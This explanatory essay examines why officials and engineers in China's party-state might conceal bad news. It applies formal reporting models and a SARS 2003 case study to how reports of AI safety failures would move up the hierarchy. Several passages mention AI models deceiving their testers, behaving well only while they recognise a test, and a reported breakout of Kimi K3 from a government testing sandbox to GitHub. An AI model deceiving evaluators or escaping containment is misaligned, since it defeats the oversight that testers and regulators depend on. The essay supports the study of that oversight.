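# Incentives to Conceal Bad News in Party-State Hierarchies and the Reporting of AI Safety Failures

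## How information moves up a party-state, and where an AI failure would enter

China is a party-state, where one ruling party controls appointments and discipline throughout the government. Officials in such a system answer chiefly to the superiors who decide their promotion and punishment, and much less to voters, courts or the press. Political scientists call this upward accountability, and it can harm whoever reports bad news early. China also has some of the world's leading AI developers. Suppose an engineer at one of them sees a model deceive the people testing it. Who must the engineer tell, and who would be harmed by the report?

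One view is that the people nearest an AI failure would keep quiet because they would suffer for reporting it. The other is that the state would act quickly and forcefully once its leaders knew, because they can compel disclosure and command both companies and local governments. The COVID-19 outbreak supplies evidence for both. Lv, Luo and Duckett (2021), in *Centralization vs. Decentralization in COVID-19 Responses*, found that Wuhan's city government kept accurate case reports from reaching the centre, and that from about 20 January 2020 the centre mobilised quickly to contain the disease. Some writers have since argued that Chinese cover-ups foreshadow an AI disaster. Whether they do depends largely on who stands between the engineer and the leadership, and on what each of them has to fear.

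### Superiors, targets and vetoes

Lv and colleagues describe the Chinese state as having five levels, from the national government down to the township. Each level has a government led by a Party committee. The committee's secretary is in charge in practice, and the Party decides who fills the main government posts. An official in a specialised department, such as health, receives binding orders from local leaders at the same level and non-binding professional instructions from the same department one level up. The official's career depends on carrying out the local leaders' orders, and officials normally follow those orders when the two conflict.

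Those local leaders' own superiors judge them through the target responsibility system, setting them numerical or pass-fail targets and deciding their careers by the results. Edin's 2003 study, *State Capacity and Local Agent Control in China*, shows how this worked in townships, drawing on some 150 interviews with officials and entrepreneurs in prosperous coastal counties in the late 1990s. Township heads and Party secretaries signed contracts with the county above them and took personal responsibility for meeting the targets. One township in Shandong had to reach an industrial output of 700 million yuan, with sales of 830 million and profits of 54 million. The county then ranked its township leaders against one another.

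Soft targets counted least. Hard targets, mostly economic, brought bonuses and political credit. A few targets ranked above these and had veto power (*yipiao fojue*, usually translated "one-vote veto"). A leader who missed one lost the credit for everything else that year. Two veto targets, family planning and social order, applied across the country. One county in Zhejiang defined a breach of social order as embezzlement of more than 200,000 yuan, violence that killed someone, or a demonstration of more than 50 people.

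Under a rule like that, a township leader who falls slightly short on output loses a few points, but one with a recorded demonstration of 51 people fails the whole year's evaluation and would gain a great deal if the record showed 49. Edin did not set out to measure falsification, and concluded that the contracts had strengthened the centre's control over its local agents, so that it could get its way on the matters it cared about most. That conclusion favours the other side of the dispute.

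The veto is still in use. SCCEI's *How Zero-Tolerance Accountability Rules Can Produce “Lying Flat” Officials*, a brief from a Stanford University research centre, summarises a 2025 study of 276 Chinese cities by Chen, He, Liu and Zhou. Until 2018, a major workplace accident (three or more deaths) hurt a city leader's prospects without ending them, and the city government tried to compensate in the following weeks. Registrations of new firms rose by about 9.7 per cent and environmental penalties by about 2.8 per cent. A 2018 reform made such accidents a veto item, and the extra effort disappeared. Major accidents fell from 223 in 2017 to 39 in 2022. SCCEI credits the reform with the fall, though the official count would also fall if fewer accidents were reported. The study did not measure how honestly officials report accidents, but officials whose effort depends this closely on their chances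 of promotion have good reason to care whether an accident is recorded.

The Party has changed how it evaluates officials since Edin's fieldwork. *Reassessing the Performance Evaluation System in the Xi Jinping Era* (Wang 2018) argues that the ranking of soft, hard and veto targets no longer captures how officials are judged. None of these works lists an AI failure as a veto item. If such a failure damaged an official's career, it would probably do so through something officials are already judged on: social order if the public became alarmed, or growth if a prized local company had to withdraw its product.

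### The chain from the engineer to the leadership

The engineer would normally tell a manager first. Both are private employees, and the target system does not grade them. At this stage they risk annoying a superior and delaying a launch, as employees would outside a party-state.

The next link runs from company management to a local regulator, most likely the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of public AI services. The company already deals with this office, because developers file their public services through local cyberspace offices. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* reports 796 filed services by 28 February 2026. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes the filing for large models as more thorough than the older registration of algorithms,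 which continues alongside it.

It is less clear whether the company must report what its engineer saw. The *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* (China Law Library's English version), in force since November 2025, give most companies four hours to tell the provincial office about a serious cybersecurity incident. But they define an incident by harm to networks, systems or data, and a model that misleads its testers may have harmed none of these. A leading standards body's guide to AI emergencies mentions the risks of the most capable models only briefly, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. A company that does report may lose time, money and the regulator's goodwill. Local officials may not welcome the news either, if they count the company's growth towards their own targets.

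Somebody in the provincial office must then decide whether to send the report on to the CAC's headquarters in Beijing. Both sender and recipient are officials, so upward accountability applies in full. *How Do Toothless Tigers Bite?* (Zhang, Xu and Liu, 2024) draws on three months of fieldwork in a county-level cyberspace office in eastern China, including interviews with 42 current and former staff. The office answered to higher cyberspace offices, which offered occasional professional guidance, and to the local Party committee, which controlled its budget, its staffing and every promotion or punishment. An official who sends embarrassing news to Beijing may therefore be informing on the people who will decide that official's next post. For the county staff, the worst outcome was a superior finding a problem they had missed, and they tried to settle matters before superiors found out.

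With an AI failure, that habit could look like diligence. The office would call the company, the company would patch the model, and both would close the file. Nobody at the CAC would then notice that two other provinces had had the same problem. The law leaves some room for this. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come Into Effect* (2025) explains that the province's one-hour deadline for telling Beijing covers only the two gravest grades of incident, so much depends on how an incident is graded. The county office is limited evidence, however, because it had seven employees, few technical skills and the job of policing online speech. A provincial office that handles AI filings is presumably better equipped.

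A Party commission on cyberspace affairs sits above the CAC, and the top leadership sits above the commission. Reports at these levels also pass between officials, but confusion over who is responsible may be a bigger obstacle than fear. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* names the CAC, several ministries and the army among the bodies with a stake, and concludes that Beijing still has no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks from the most advanced AI.

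China's leaders have at least made their interest in keeping AI under control public. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), in September 2024 a safety framework issued under the CAC's guidance raised the possibility of losing control of AI, and in July 2026 President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". Guidelines of May 2026 require developers of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) to improve their ability to discover and block improper behaviour. This attention from the top makes a warning from a lower official more welcome, but it also makes it worse for that official to have been in charge when something went wrong.

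The public comes last, and the state can act without it. Leaders can have a model withdrawn and never announce why.

Information can also reach the top through parallel channels, which bypass the officials it may embarrass. *Bypass the Lying Mouths* (2016) describes how the Party gets raw data directly rather than through lower officials who have reasons to distort it. The CAC runs a hotline for cybersecurity incidents, and the 2025 rules encourage individuals to report major ones, so an engineer could in principle call the regulator without a manager's permission. Foreign testers provide another route. In August 2026, the American cybersecurity firm Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had broken out of a British government testing environment. The Straits Times covered the story in *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns*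 (2026), so Chinese regulators could learn of the reported breakout from the press, regardless of what Moonshot had told them.

### Why the first sign is usually doubtful

Alarming model behaviour means conduct by an AI system that suggests it may deceive, evade limits or act against its developer's intent. The definition says "suggests" because engineers can see a system's outputs and logs but not its intentions. A false statement to a tester may be a lie or an ordinary error, and odd traffic from a training server may come from the model, an intruder or a badly configured firewall. The behaviour may appear once in a thousand runs and not recur when someone tries to reproduce it. Test designers also invent scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, so a sceptical manager can always ask whether the model was only acting out the scenario.

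The Kimi K3 episode raised this problem at once. Frontier Security took the model's escape to GitHub, a public code-sharing site, as a sign of insufficient controls on the model. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) describes the dispute that followed over both the configuration of the test environment and the model's guardrails. Such doubt gives careful officials an honest reason to wait, and officials who want the matter to go away can use the same reason.

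### Four situations that look like silence

Four different situations look the same to an outsider because nobody announces anything. In one, the company does not know about the failure. If a model recognises a test and behaves well until the test ends, the records contain nothing to report. In another, people have noticed something but are unsure what it is. For example, an engineer may have three transcripts in which the model appears to mislead a tester, but be unable to reproduce them and want another week.

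Concealment is knowingly withholding or falsifying information that one has a duty to pass on, as when a manager deletes those three transcripts from a file that the provincial office has demanded. Reporting upward without publishing is a separate case, in which the company gives the CAC everything, the CAC orders a repair, and neither tells the public.

The argument from upward accountability is mainly about concealment, because ignorance often has technical causes and the leadership can still act on a confidential report. But doubt and concealment are hard to separate. A manager can choose to stay unsure by not paying for a follow-up test, and superiors who punish bad news reward that choice. Cheng (2026), in *Wuhan*, a review of Dali Yang's book of the same name on the COVID-19 outbreak, uses Yang's phrase "organizational climate of silence" to describe what can result, and traces it partly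 to evaluations that penalise officials for negative events.

Counting publications cannot distinguish between these situations. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports a survey by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the model. The companies may have tested many of the others privately, and may have shown the results to a regulator.

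## Formal models of when a subordinate hides bad news

Economists model the decision to hide bad news by comparing the consequences of reporting it with those of keeping quiet. A subordinate who reports a problem immediately faces blame, delay or a lost promotion, while one who keeps quiet suffers only if the problem comes out, but then usually suffers more. Readers can use a model of this choice to work out which rule changes would alter it, but not to establish that any Chinese official or engineer hid anything. The numbers below are invented.

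### Reporting against silence

Call the penalty for an honest report R, the penalty for concealment that a superior discovers H, and the chance of discovery q. Silence then costs qH on average, and a subordinate who cares only about these penalties conceals when

qH < R

Suppose reporting bad news does 4 units of damage to a subordinate's career (R), and being caught hiding it does 10 (H). If the chance of discovery is 0.3, silence does 3 units of damage on average, so the subordinate does better by staying silent. If the chance is 0.5, the average damage from silence rises to 5, so the subordinate does better by reporting. The two choices are equally damaging when the chance of discovery is 0.4, which is R divided by H.

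The model so far assumes that the subordinate knows the problem is real, but an engineer with three odd transcripts does not know this. Let s be the chance that the problem proves real, and assume that nobody punishes silence about a problem that never existed. The engineer still loses 4 by reporting honestly, because the launch slips and the manager is annoyed either way. The expected loss from silence is now sqH. With s and q both at 0.5, this is 2.5, so silence is again the better choice, even though the same chance of discovery favoured reporting when the problem was certain.

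| Chance the problem is real (s) | Chance of discovery (q) | Expected cost of silence | Cost of reporting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 3 | 4 | Silence |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 4 | Report |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4 | Silence |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 4 | Report |

As evidence accumulates, s rises, and q rises too because more people have seen the problem and more records mention it. Once both are close to 1, the expected loss from silence is nearly 10, and everyone reports as long as R is smaller than H. The same official may therefore withhold a doubtful case in the first week and report it fully in the fourth, even though neither the official's character nor the rules have changed. These incentives would produce a burst of disclosure after a period of silence, as with SARS in 2003, so such a burst does not prove that the incentives were sound at the start.

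A subordinate who stays silent today can still report later. Suppose another week of testing will show whether the problem is real, nothing will leak in the meantime, and superiors treat a late report no worse than an early one. A subordinate who waits then loses 4 if the problem is real and nothing if it is not, or 2 on average. That is less than the loss from reporting today (4) or never reporting (2.5). To get the report today, superiors would have to raise the loss from a late report above 8.

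### Harsher punishment and leniency

A leader who responds to a cover-up by doubling both penalties, to 8 for reporting and 20 for concealment, doesn't change the subordinate's choice, because only the ratio of the penalties matters. With s and q at 0.5, the expected penalty is 5 for silence and 8 for reporting, so the subordinate still stays silent. Raising only the penalty for concealment does work, although here it would have to go from 10 to more than 16. Marinovic and Varas (2016) similarly find, in *No news is good news*, that when companies risk lawsuits for withholding bad news, a stricter legal environment may be an efficient way to get more information to investors.

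The target system described earlier makes this remedy hard to apply. Under a one-vote veto, an official can lose the whole year's credit for the event itself, so there is little left to take away if the official also hid it. If R is 9 and the heaviest available penalty is 10, s times q has to exceed 0.9 for reporting to be the better choice. Prison is a heavier penalty, but it applies only in grave cases.

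Harsh penalties for an event are meant to make officials prevent it, and up to a point they do. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, modelled people who can report their own harmful acts to an authority, such as a firm that has discharged a pollutant. Such a person chooses the smaller of R, the penalty for reporting, and qH, the expected penalty for hiding, so only the smaller one deters the act. If H is 10 and q is 0.5, qH is 5, and raising R from 4 to 5 strengthens prevention. Raising R above 5 adds nothing to prevention and makes people stop reporting.

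This limit hardly matters where discovery is nearly certain. The deaths of three workers are difficult to hide, which is one reason to think that China's veto on major workplace accidents prevented some accidents. The limit matters more in AI testing, where a model's strange answer in a single test run is easy to hide.

Kaplow and Shavell's remedy is leniency for people who come forward. The authority keeps the penalty for concealment as high as it can and sets the penalty for an honest report at or slightly below the expected penalty for silence. With H at 10 and q at 0.3, R falls from 4 to 3. Everyone then reports, and the harmful act is no more attractive than before, because anyone who stayed silent already faced an expected penalty of only 3. The authority also saves the expense of investigating people who confess. It has to be more lenient when it is less likely to detect concealment.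 If q is 0.1, R can be no more than 1.

In that model, doubt about whether an act will cause harm does not change the reporting rule, because people report only after the harm has happened. An early warning about an AI system comes before any harm. R must then be no more than sqH, which is 2.5 when both chances are 0.5, so leniency that is enough for a confirmed breach can be too little for a suspected one. Greater leniency would presumably also bring more false alarms, and Kaplow and Shavell show that self-reporting may not be worthwhile if reports cost too much to process.

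Some people will stay silent even if reporting would reduce their penalty. The reduction may be too small, or they may misjudge the risk of discovery, not realise what they have done, or know that nobody is likely to find out. Reporting can also hurt an official's career. China's incident-reporting rules contain a leniency clause, but a regulation can reduce a fine more easily than it can make a local Party committee promote an official whose report embarrassed it.

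An organization could also make concealment harder. Sun (2024) models an agent who can hide bad news, at some loss to herself, from an evaluator deciding whether to fire her, and who does so when she gains enough by it. If the engineer could keep the problem quiet only by altering records, and the effort and risk of doing so amounted to a loss of 2, the loss from silence would rise from 2.5 to 4.5 and reporting would be the better choice. Logs that staff cannot edit might have this effect, but only for what the logs record.

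### Why early warning is expensive

In the inequality, superiors can set R as they please. Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, ask why an employer who badly wants early warning might still leave employees worse off for giving it. In their model, an employer hires someone to run a project. The employee chooses how hard to work, which the employer cannot see, and then privately learns how likely the project is to succeed. The employee then reports to the employer, who may cancel the project.

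An employer doesn't have to pay extra for honest reports if its response to them doesn't affect the project. For example, it might make a side investment that pays off if the project fails. It can then still pay the employee by results alone, and the employee loses nothing by telling the truth. This doesn't work if the employer cancels the project, because there is then no result on which to base the employee's pay.

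The employer must therefore pay for the warning. Suppose the employee gets a bonus of 100 for success and nothing for failure, and the employer wants to cancel every project with less than a 40 per cent chance of success. The payment for a warning then has to be 40. An employee who sees a 30 per cent chance expects only 30 from staying silent and so gives warning, while one who sees a 50 per cent chance expects 50 and continues the project. An employee who gives warning earns less than one who succeeds, but more than one who stays silent and fails.

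But an employee who has idled can also collect the 40. To keep people working, the employer has to raise the bonus for success, which makes the scheme more expensive. Levitt and Snyder find that the employer does best by promising in advance to let some projects run even though they will probably lose money. An employer who cannot make such a promise may do better not to seek early warning.

The Chinese state's ability to act forcefully may therefore not make up for late reporting. If a regulator is known for pulling products at the first sign of trouble, a company has a strong reason not to report that sign. Once an AI model is withdrawn, no one can learn whether it would have done harm, so the engineer cannot prove that the warning was right, and the company can always maintain that it lost a product for nothing. The parallel is limited because the employer in the formal model weighs only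 profits and wages. A government that feared a catastrophe would be unlikely to let a dangerous AI model run to keep its developers motivated, and would have to pay more for warnings or find the problems itself.

To find out for itself, the superior has to raise q, which researchers have also tried in the field. Levitt and Snyder expect employers to rely on monitoring where it is easy, as with a bank teller, and less in research and development, where it is harder. They also see value in independent auditors, who did not cause the problem and have no reason to hide it. But an auditor who overlooks something then has a reason to hide their own mistake. Outside testers of AI models would be in the same position.

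A subordinate may also distort a report without concealing any particular event. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast 1993) models workers whose supervisors cannot measure their work directly and must judge it subjectively. The supervisor compares a worker's findings with what the supervisor already believes, and a finding far from that belief looks like careless work. The worker therefore learns to guess the supervisor's opinion and shift the reported findings towards it. The paper concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay so that its workers report honestly.

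Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honest reporting. Few promotion systems come close to that ideal. A test engineer whose manager sincerely believes that strange outputs are artefacts of the test has good reason to write "probably an artefact". Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, models groups whose members choose how to interpret and remember public signals about their prospects, and shows how denial can become collective. Penalties for concealment would do little to prevent this, because the members have persuaded themselves that they have nothing to conceal.

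### What survives a long chain

If each of five layers between the engineer and the leadership forwards 80 per cent of the reports it receives, about 33 per cent (0.8^5) reach the top. About two-thirds of the reports are lost, even though each layer withholds only a fifth of what it receives.

The figure depends on every layer dropping the same share of reports, choosing independently, and recovering nothing that an earlier layer dropped. None of these conditions is likely to hold exactly. If three of the five layers have no stake in the matter and forward everything, 64 per cent of reports get through. If all five would drop the same kind of report, the lowest layer removes those reports and the other 80 per cent get through. Most of the loss probably occurs where officials have something to fear, and a distant office in Beijing may have less to fear than the province that hosts the company.

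Some information is lost without anyone meaning to hide it. The economist Gordon Tullock, who worked for nine years in the US State Department, called this "whispering down the lane". An Econlib essay by Haeffele and Hobson quotes his view that error grows exponentially with the number of people in the chain and the complexity of the message. A claim that a model behaved differently when it seemed to recognise a test is more complex than a count of deaths, and an official with ten minutes to summarise it will probably leave out the part that matters. According to Mises Wire, Tullock also doubted that each official has an incentive to pass on the best information.

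Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, argues that officials distort what they send upward and that, under many common conditions, the distortions accumulate with each level. The people at the top of a tall hierarchy may then receive a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already thought and wanted. This is worse than random error, which would exaggerate a danger about as often as it understated one. Downs concludes that leaders need duplicate and parallel channels, even though these look wasteful. In the example with five layers, adding an independent channel that delivered the news half the time would raise the chance that it reached the top from 33 to 66 per cent.

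Leaders could also correct for the bias by treating silence as a bad sign. In the standard theory of disclosure, a person with moderately bad news reveals it so that nobody mistakes it for the worst. The person with slightly worse news then has the same reason to speak, and so on, until only the worst news stays hidden and everyone can infer it from silence. The two-person laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* only partly matched this theory. Senders revealed good information and withheld less favourable information, but without repeated feedback, receivers were not suspicious enough of what was left out. A leader waiting for news of AI failures has a harder task than those receivers, because silence may mean that nobody has seen one.

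### What autocracy adds

Few of these models require a dictatorship. Downs's theory covers organisations in both democratic and totalitarian societies, including the Catholic Church, the University of California and the Chinese Communist army. Levitt and Snyder's example of an organisation in which bad news will almost certainly not travel upward is the police department, where officers deal only with their direct superiors and punishments are severe when problems come out. Stockfisch, in a RAND report on American defence management, argued that the quality of the Pentagon's information could not improve until people there recognised how incentives shaped it. The results on yes men require only a superior and a subordinate, and those on leniency require only an authority and someone it can punish.

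The argument in *Why Resource-poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (Egorov, Guriev and Sonin, 2009) depends on autocracy. An earlier version, *Media Freedom, Bureaucratic Incentives, and the Resource Curse*, describes a ruler who has neither competitive elections nor separate branches of government to keep officials in check. The ruler can learn what officials are doing from a secret service or from the media. A secret service may collude with the officials it watches, and preventing that is costly. Free media gather information from many places and restrain officials, but they also help citizens coordinate against the ruler. A ruler with plenty of oil revenue has less need of capable officials and less reason to take that risk, so the theory predicts that resource-poor dictators will allow freer media. The paper supports this with panel data, which follow the same countries over time.

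A democratic leader may dislike the press just as much but cannot choose whether to allow it. The model also explains why an autocrat might want news of an AI failure to reach the top but not the newspapers. An internal inspectorate can inform the leader without informing the public, but its inspectors may collude with the people they inspect.

Dixit (2006) models officials who know what it costs to provide a public good and a ruler who does not. To get the truth from them, the ruler has to leave them some extra income. Predatory rulers are less willing to give up this money, and accept worse public services instead. Whether this applies to China depends on how far its leaders want what the public wants. Like almost everyone, they would probably want to prevent an AI disaster.

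Elsewhere, autocracy matters because it changes the sizes of q, R and H. A press that cannot report a failure makes early discovery less likely, which lowers q. R is high when the superior whom a report would embarrass also controls the subordinate's next post, as the local Party committee did in the county cyberspace office. But a leadership that can seize a company's records and dismiss a mayor within days can sharply raise both q and H once it decides to look. The party-state therefore gives subordinates stronger reasons to stay silent while a problem is obscure and stronger reasons to disclose it once it no longer is.

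### Duty and loyalty

People report problems for reasons besides fear of punishment. Engineers have professional standards, and some officials care about the public. Downs assumes that officials can be motivated by loyalty, pride in good work and a wish to serve the public interest, as well as by power, income and an easy life. Haeffele and Hobson, one of whom worked in a US federal agency, warn on Econlib against using Tullock's analysis to explain everything officials do.

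The model can include conscience by adding a term D for the guilt a person would feel about staying silent. Reporting is then worthwhile when sqH + D is at least R. With the earlier figures of 2.5 for sqH and 4 for R, a D of 1.5 is enough, so mild guilt can change the decision in a close case. The guilt would have to be much stronger where a report ends a career, and it may weaken when the person doubts that there is any danger to report.

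The number of people who can act on their scruples also matters. Suppose three people in ten would report bad news whatever the penalties, and the other seven would conceal it. If ten engineers chosen at random see the same transcript, the chance that at least one reports it is about 97 per cent. If the report must then pass through three officials in turn, each of whom can stop it, the chance that all three let it through is under 3 per cent. A sense of duty is therefore most useful where many people see the evidence and any of them can go straight to someone with the power to act.

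Loyalty can also lead a subordinate to hide bad news from outsiders. Downs describes a type of official, the advocate, who is fair-minded inside the organisation but fiercely partisan in its conflicts with outsiders. Downs also expects senior officials to value personal loyalty in their immediate subordinates, because every senior official has to do things that would be very embarrassing if they became public. An engineer who fits the advocate type might tell the company's managers everything about a safety failure on the first day without telling the regulator anything.

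## Case report: SARS in 2003

SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome) is a pneumonia caused by a coronavirus. It first appeared in Guangdong province in November 2002, infected more than 5,300 people in mainland China and killed 349 of them. *The SARS Epidemic and Its Aftermath in China* (Yanzhong Huang, 2004) attributes the slow response to a habit of secrecy, officials who answered only to their superiors, and a divided bureaucracy. Some of the details come from press reports of the time, and Chinese and Hong Kong records contradict a few of them.

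News of the outbreak stopped at different points in Guangdong and Beijing. In Guangdong, doctors' reports reached the provincial government and the Ministry of Health within weeks, but hardly anyone told other provinces, Hong Kong or the public. In Beijing, the city government kept the scale of the outbreak from the national leadership.

### Guangdong, November to February

The earliest known patient fell ill in the city of Foshan on 16 November 2002. *Epidemiologic Clues to SARS Origin in China*, a 2004 paper by staff of Guangdong's disease control centre and foreign colleagues, reports that investigators identified this case only later, in a retrospective search. By mid-December health workers had noticed a strange disease. At the start of January two patients in the city of Heyuan infected several hospital staff, and a team of experts went there to investigate. In Guangzhou, the provincial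 capital, a doctor treating a patient from Heyuan alerted the local anti-epidemic station. Huang infers that the news then passed through the provincial health bureau to the Ministry of Health, because a team from the ministry arrived in Guangzhou on 20 January. Medical uncertainty is enough to explain the delay up to this point, because doctors in several cities had each seen a few cases of an unknown pneumonia and nobody had yet connected them.

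Accounts differ about what happened next. In Huang's version, which follows *The Washington Post*, the experts' report reached the provincial health bureau on 27 January marked "top secret", and for three days no official with permission to open it was available. The bureau then sent a bulletin to hospitals, but most staff were away for the Chinese New Year. The report did not mention that the disease seemed very contagious. ChinaFile's *How the Chinese Spread SARS* also describes the unopened document, but relies on the same newspaper article.

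A chronology in a Chinese science journal, Feng Changgen's *关于 SARS的发展与学术动态* (2003), contradicts this. According to the chronology, the experts recognised on 21 January that the disease was extremely infectious and finished their report that night. On 23 January the health bureau sent the whole province a notice based on the report, with information on symptoms, disinfection and ventilation and a request to report cases promptly. An inquiry by Hong Kong's Legislative Council also dates the notice to 23 January, and the Council's *Gathering of information/intelligence about epidemic of infectious diseases in the Mainland* adds that the attached report contained detailed advice on infection control. The inquiry had no obvious reason to flatter Guangdong, whose officials had ignored Hong Kong's questions. The conflicting accounts may describe two different documents, but the three lost days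 are still not a reliable example of the harm secrecy caused.

The notice's limited distribution is a better example. The inquiry found that the province did not send it to Hong Kong's health department or the World Health Organization (WHO), and that the public could not read it. According to Huang, the secret classification also stopped Guangdong's health officials from discussing the outbreak with other provinces.

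Chinese law supported this silence. Under the rules implementing the State Secrets Law, an outbreak of infectious disease was a state secret until the Ministry of Health, or a body it had authorised, announced it. A doctor or journalist who spoke first risked prosecution. Provincial governments needed the ministry's authorisation to publish news of an epidemic. Local officials also had no legal duty to report atypical pneumonia, as doctors then called the disease, because it was not on the list of notifiable infectious diseases.

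On 10 February, Hong Kong's director of health, Margaret Chan, read about the outbreak in the newspapers. She had another health official, Tse Lai-yin, telephone Guangdong. Tse could not reach anyone, so she sent a fax asking how many people were ill and how many had died. Nobody replied. The ministry had approved direct exchange between Guangdong and Hong Kong for only four diseases: cholera, malaria, viral hepatitis and HIV/AIDS. Officials who answered the fax would have exceeded their authority, so secrecy law explains their silence better than personal ambition does. The inquiry also criticised Hong Kong's own officials, who had missed more than ten local press reports in January.

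Meanwhile, reporting within the province worked well. From 3 February, hospitals had to report every suspected case by telephone to the local disease control centre, which passed it to the provincial centre the same day. New cases peaked at about 55 a day at the end of that week and then fell sharply. *Epidemiologic Clues* tentatively attributes the fall to isolating patients and other control measures that began in early February. The worst of Guangdong's epidemic was therefore over at about the time the public first heard of it.

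Huang also repeats a press report that nearly half of Guangzhou's 900 cases by the end of February were health workers, which would be about 450 people. Guangdong's records show only 343 infected health workers in the whole province by the end of April. Either the records are incomplete or the press figure is too high.

The public heard about the outbreak through rumour before the government announced it. Text messages about a "deadly flu" spread in Guangzhou on 8 February. Two days later, Cunnion (2003) posted *Pneumonia* to an international mailing list on disease outbreaks, asking whether anyone could confirm a story from a teachers' chat room that hospitals in Guangzhou had closed and people were dying. On 11 February the province held a press conference and announced 305 cases. The city of Guangzhou declared the illness "comprehensively" under control. When newspapers began to question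 how the government had handled the outbreak, the provincial propaganda bureau stopped the coverage on 23 February.

Huang cites evidence that provincial leaders worried about the local economy when deciding what to publish. That may well be true, but the ministry already knew about the outbreak, so the province's refusal to publish does not show that Guangdong was deceiving its superiors.

### Beijing, March to mid-April

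The first SARS patient in northern China entered Beijing's No. 301 military hospital on 2 March. Doctors there knew little about the disease, although hospitals in Guangdong had been treating it for two months. China's legislature, the National People's Congress, was about to hold its annual meeting and install a new government.

Much of what is known about the following weeks comes from Jiang Yanyong, a 71-year-old surgeon who had retired from No. 301. TIME's *Beijing's SARS Attack* (2003) printed translated extracts from his statement. Doctors had transferred an elderly patient from No. 301 to No. 302, an infectious diseases hospital, where ten staff caught the disease from him. Ministry of Health officials then called hospital leaders to a meeting, told them that Beijing had cases, and forbade them to publicise what they had learned, to ensure stability during the congress. A second doctor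 confirmed the instruction to TIME.

The ministry therefore knew in early March that SARS was in Beijing. What the top leaders knew is less certain. Huang considers it "safe to assume" that the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, had told the vice premier responsible for health about the disease. Huang also writes that Beijing's city government hid the extent of the outbreak from the Party leadership until April. Both could be true if the leaders knew that the disease existed but not how many people in the capital had it. On 2 April Premier Wen Jiabao chaired a meeting of the State Council, China's cabinet, which relied on a ministry briefing to declare SARS under effective control. The next day Zhang told reporters that Beijing had had 12 cases and three deaths.

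Part of the error may have come from how Beijing's hospitals were organised. The army ran 16 of the city's 175 hospitals as a largely separate system, and these hospitals withheld their SARS figures from the ministry until mid-April. Zhang, the health minister, could therefore have announced a number that was too low without making it up. But his own ministry had told hospital leaders to keep quiet, so he had reason to doubt a count as low as 12.

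Huang attributes the city government's behaviour to officials' fear that their superiors would use any mishap as a reason to pass them over for promotion. This fits what is known about how the Party judges officials, but the evidence is weaker than for the other causes. The secrecy rules exist in writing, and two doctors described the order to keep quiet during the congress. No Beijing official in these accounts has testified to hiding cases for the sake of a promotion, and Huang infers the motive from how the system works.

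Deference also prolonged the scientific uncertainty. On 18 February, after examining only two samples, the chief virologist of China's Center for Disease Control announced that the cause was the bacterium chlamydia. Researchers at a military academy in Beijing found coronavirus particles in a sample from Guangzhou on 26 February. Martin Enserink reported in *Science* in 2003 that they were the first to isolate the virus and kept quiet because their finding contradicted the official line. On 7 March the ministry was still telling the Hong Kong government that it had found no definite cause. The ministry may have been sincere, but scientists a few miles away could have reduced its uncertainty.

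Jiang watched Zhang's announcement on television and began calling colleagues. Doctors at another military hospital, No. 309, told him that their hospital alone had admitted 60 SARS patients, seven of whom had died. He wrote to two television stations, which did nothing with the letter. TIME published his account on 8 April.

Jiang was well placed to speak because he was retired and had no promotion to lose, though the secrecy rules still applied to him. He got his information from colleagues in other hospitals and then went outside the hierarchy. Many other doctors and nurses had the same information, and several confirmed his account in the following days, but only anonymously.

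Beijing's official SARS count rose slowly at first and then suddenly. Most of the later figures come from *SARS, Avian Flu, and Other Challenges*, a February 2004 report by the US Congressional Research Service.

| Date in April 2003 | Official count for Beijing | What others reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 cases, 3 deaths | | TIME |
| 8 | 19 cases, 4 deaths | 60 patients and 7 deaths at one hospital | TIME |
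| 14 | 37 cases, 4 deaths | | Feng Changgen |
| 16 | 37 cases | 100 to 200 cases, according to a WHO expert | Congressional Research Service |
| 20 | 339 confirmed, 402 suspected | | Congressional Research Service |
| 27 | More than 1,100 confirmed | | Congressional Research Service |

WHO investigators complained on 16 April that Beijing's figures left out military hospitals and suspected cases. It is unclear how many of the 302 confirmed cases added by 20 April came from army hospitals and how many from civilian hospitals that had withheld them. But some of what happened that month was plainly deliberate and can't be explained by muddled statistics. On 19 April *The Washington Post* reported that the city government had ordered more than 70 SARS patients out of hospitals so that visiting WHO teams would not find them. According to ChinaFile, the patients rode around Beijing in taxis and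 buses.

### How much was medical uncertainty?

Some specialists objected at the time to telling the story mainly as a cover-up. In May 2003 the US Congress's commission on China held a discussion, published as *Dangerous Secrets* (2003), at which the medical sociologist Gail Henderson criticised that title. She pointed out that no simple diagnostic test existed, that China had neglected public health services since Mao Zedong's death, and that any country needs some central control over announcing a new epidemic. She added that American health departments do not announce one without some kind of approval from the national disease control agency. Another speaker, Bates Gill, thought that poor data and secrecy had each made the other worse.

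China's concealment of SARS also did not break international law. *China Confronts Public Health's 'New World Order'* (Fidler, 2004) explains that governments then had to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever to the WHO. They often failed to report even those because they feared losing trade and damaging their reputations. The wish to hide an outbreak is therefore common to many kinds of government.

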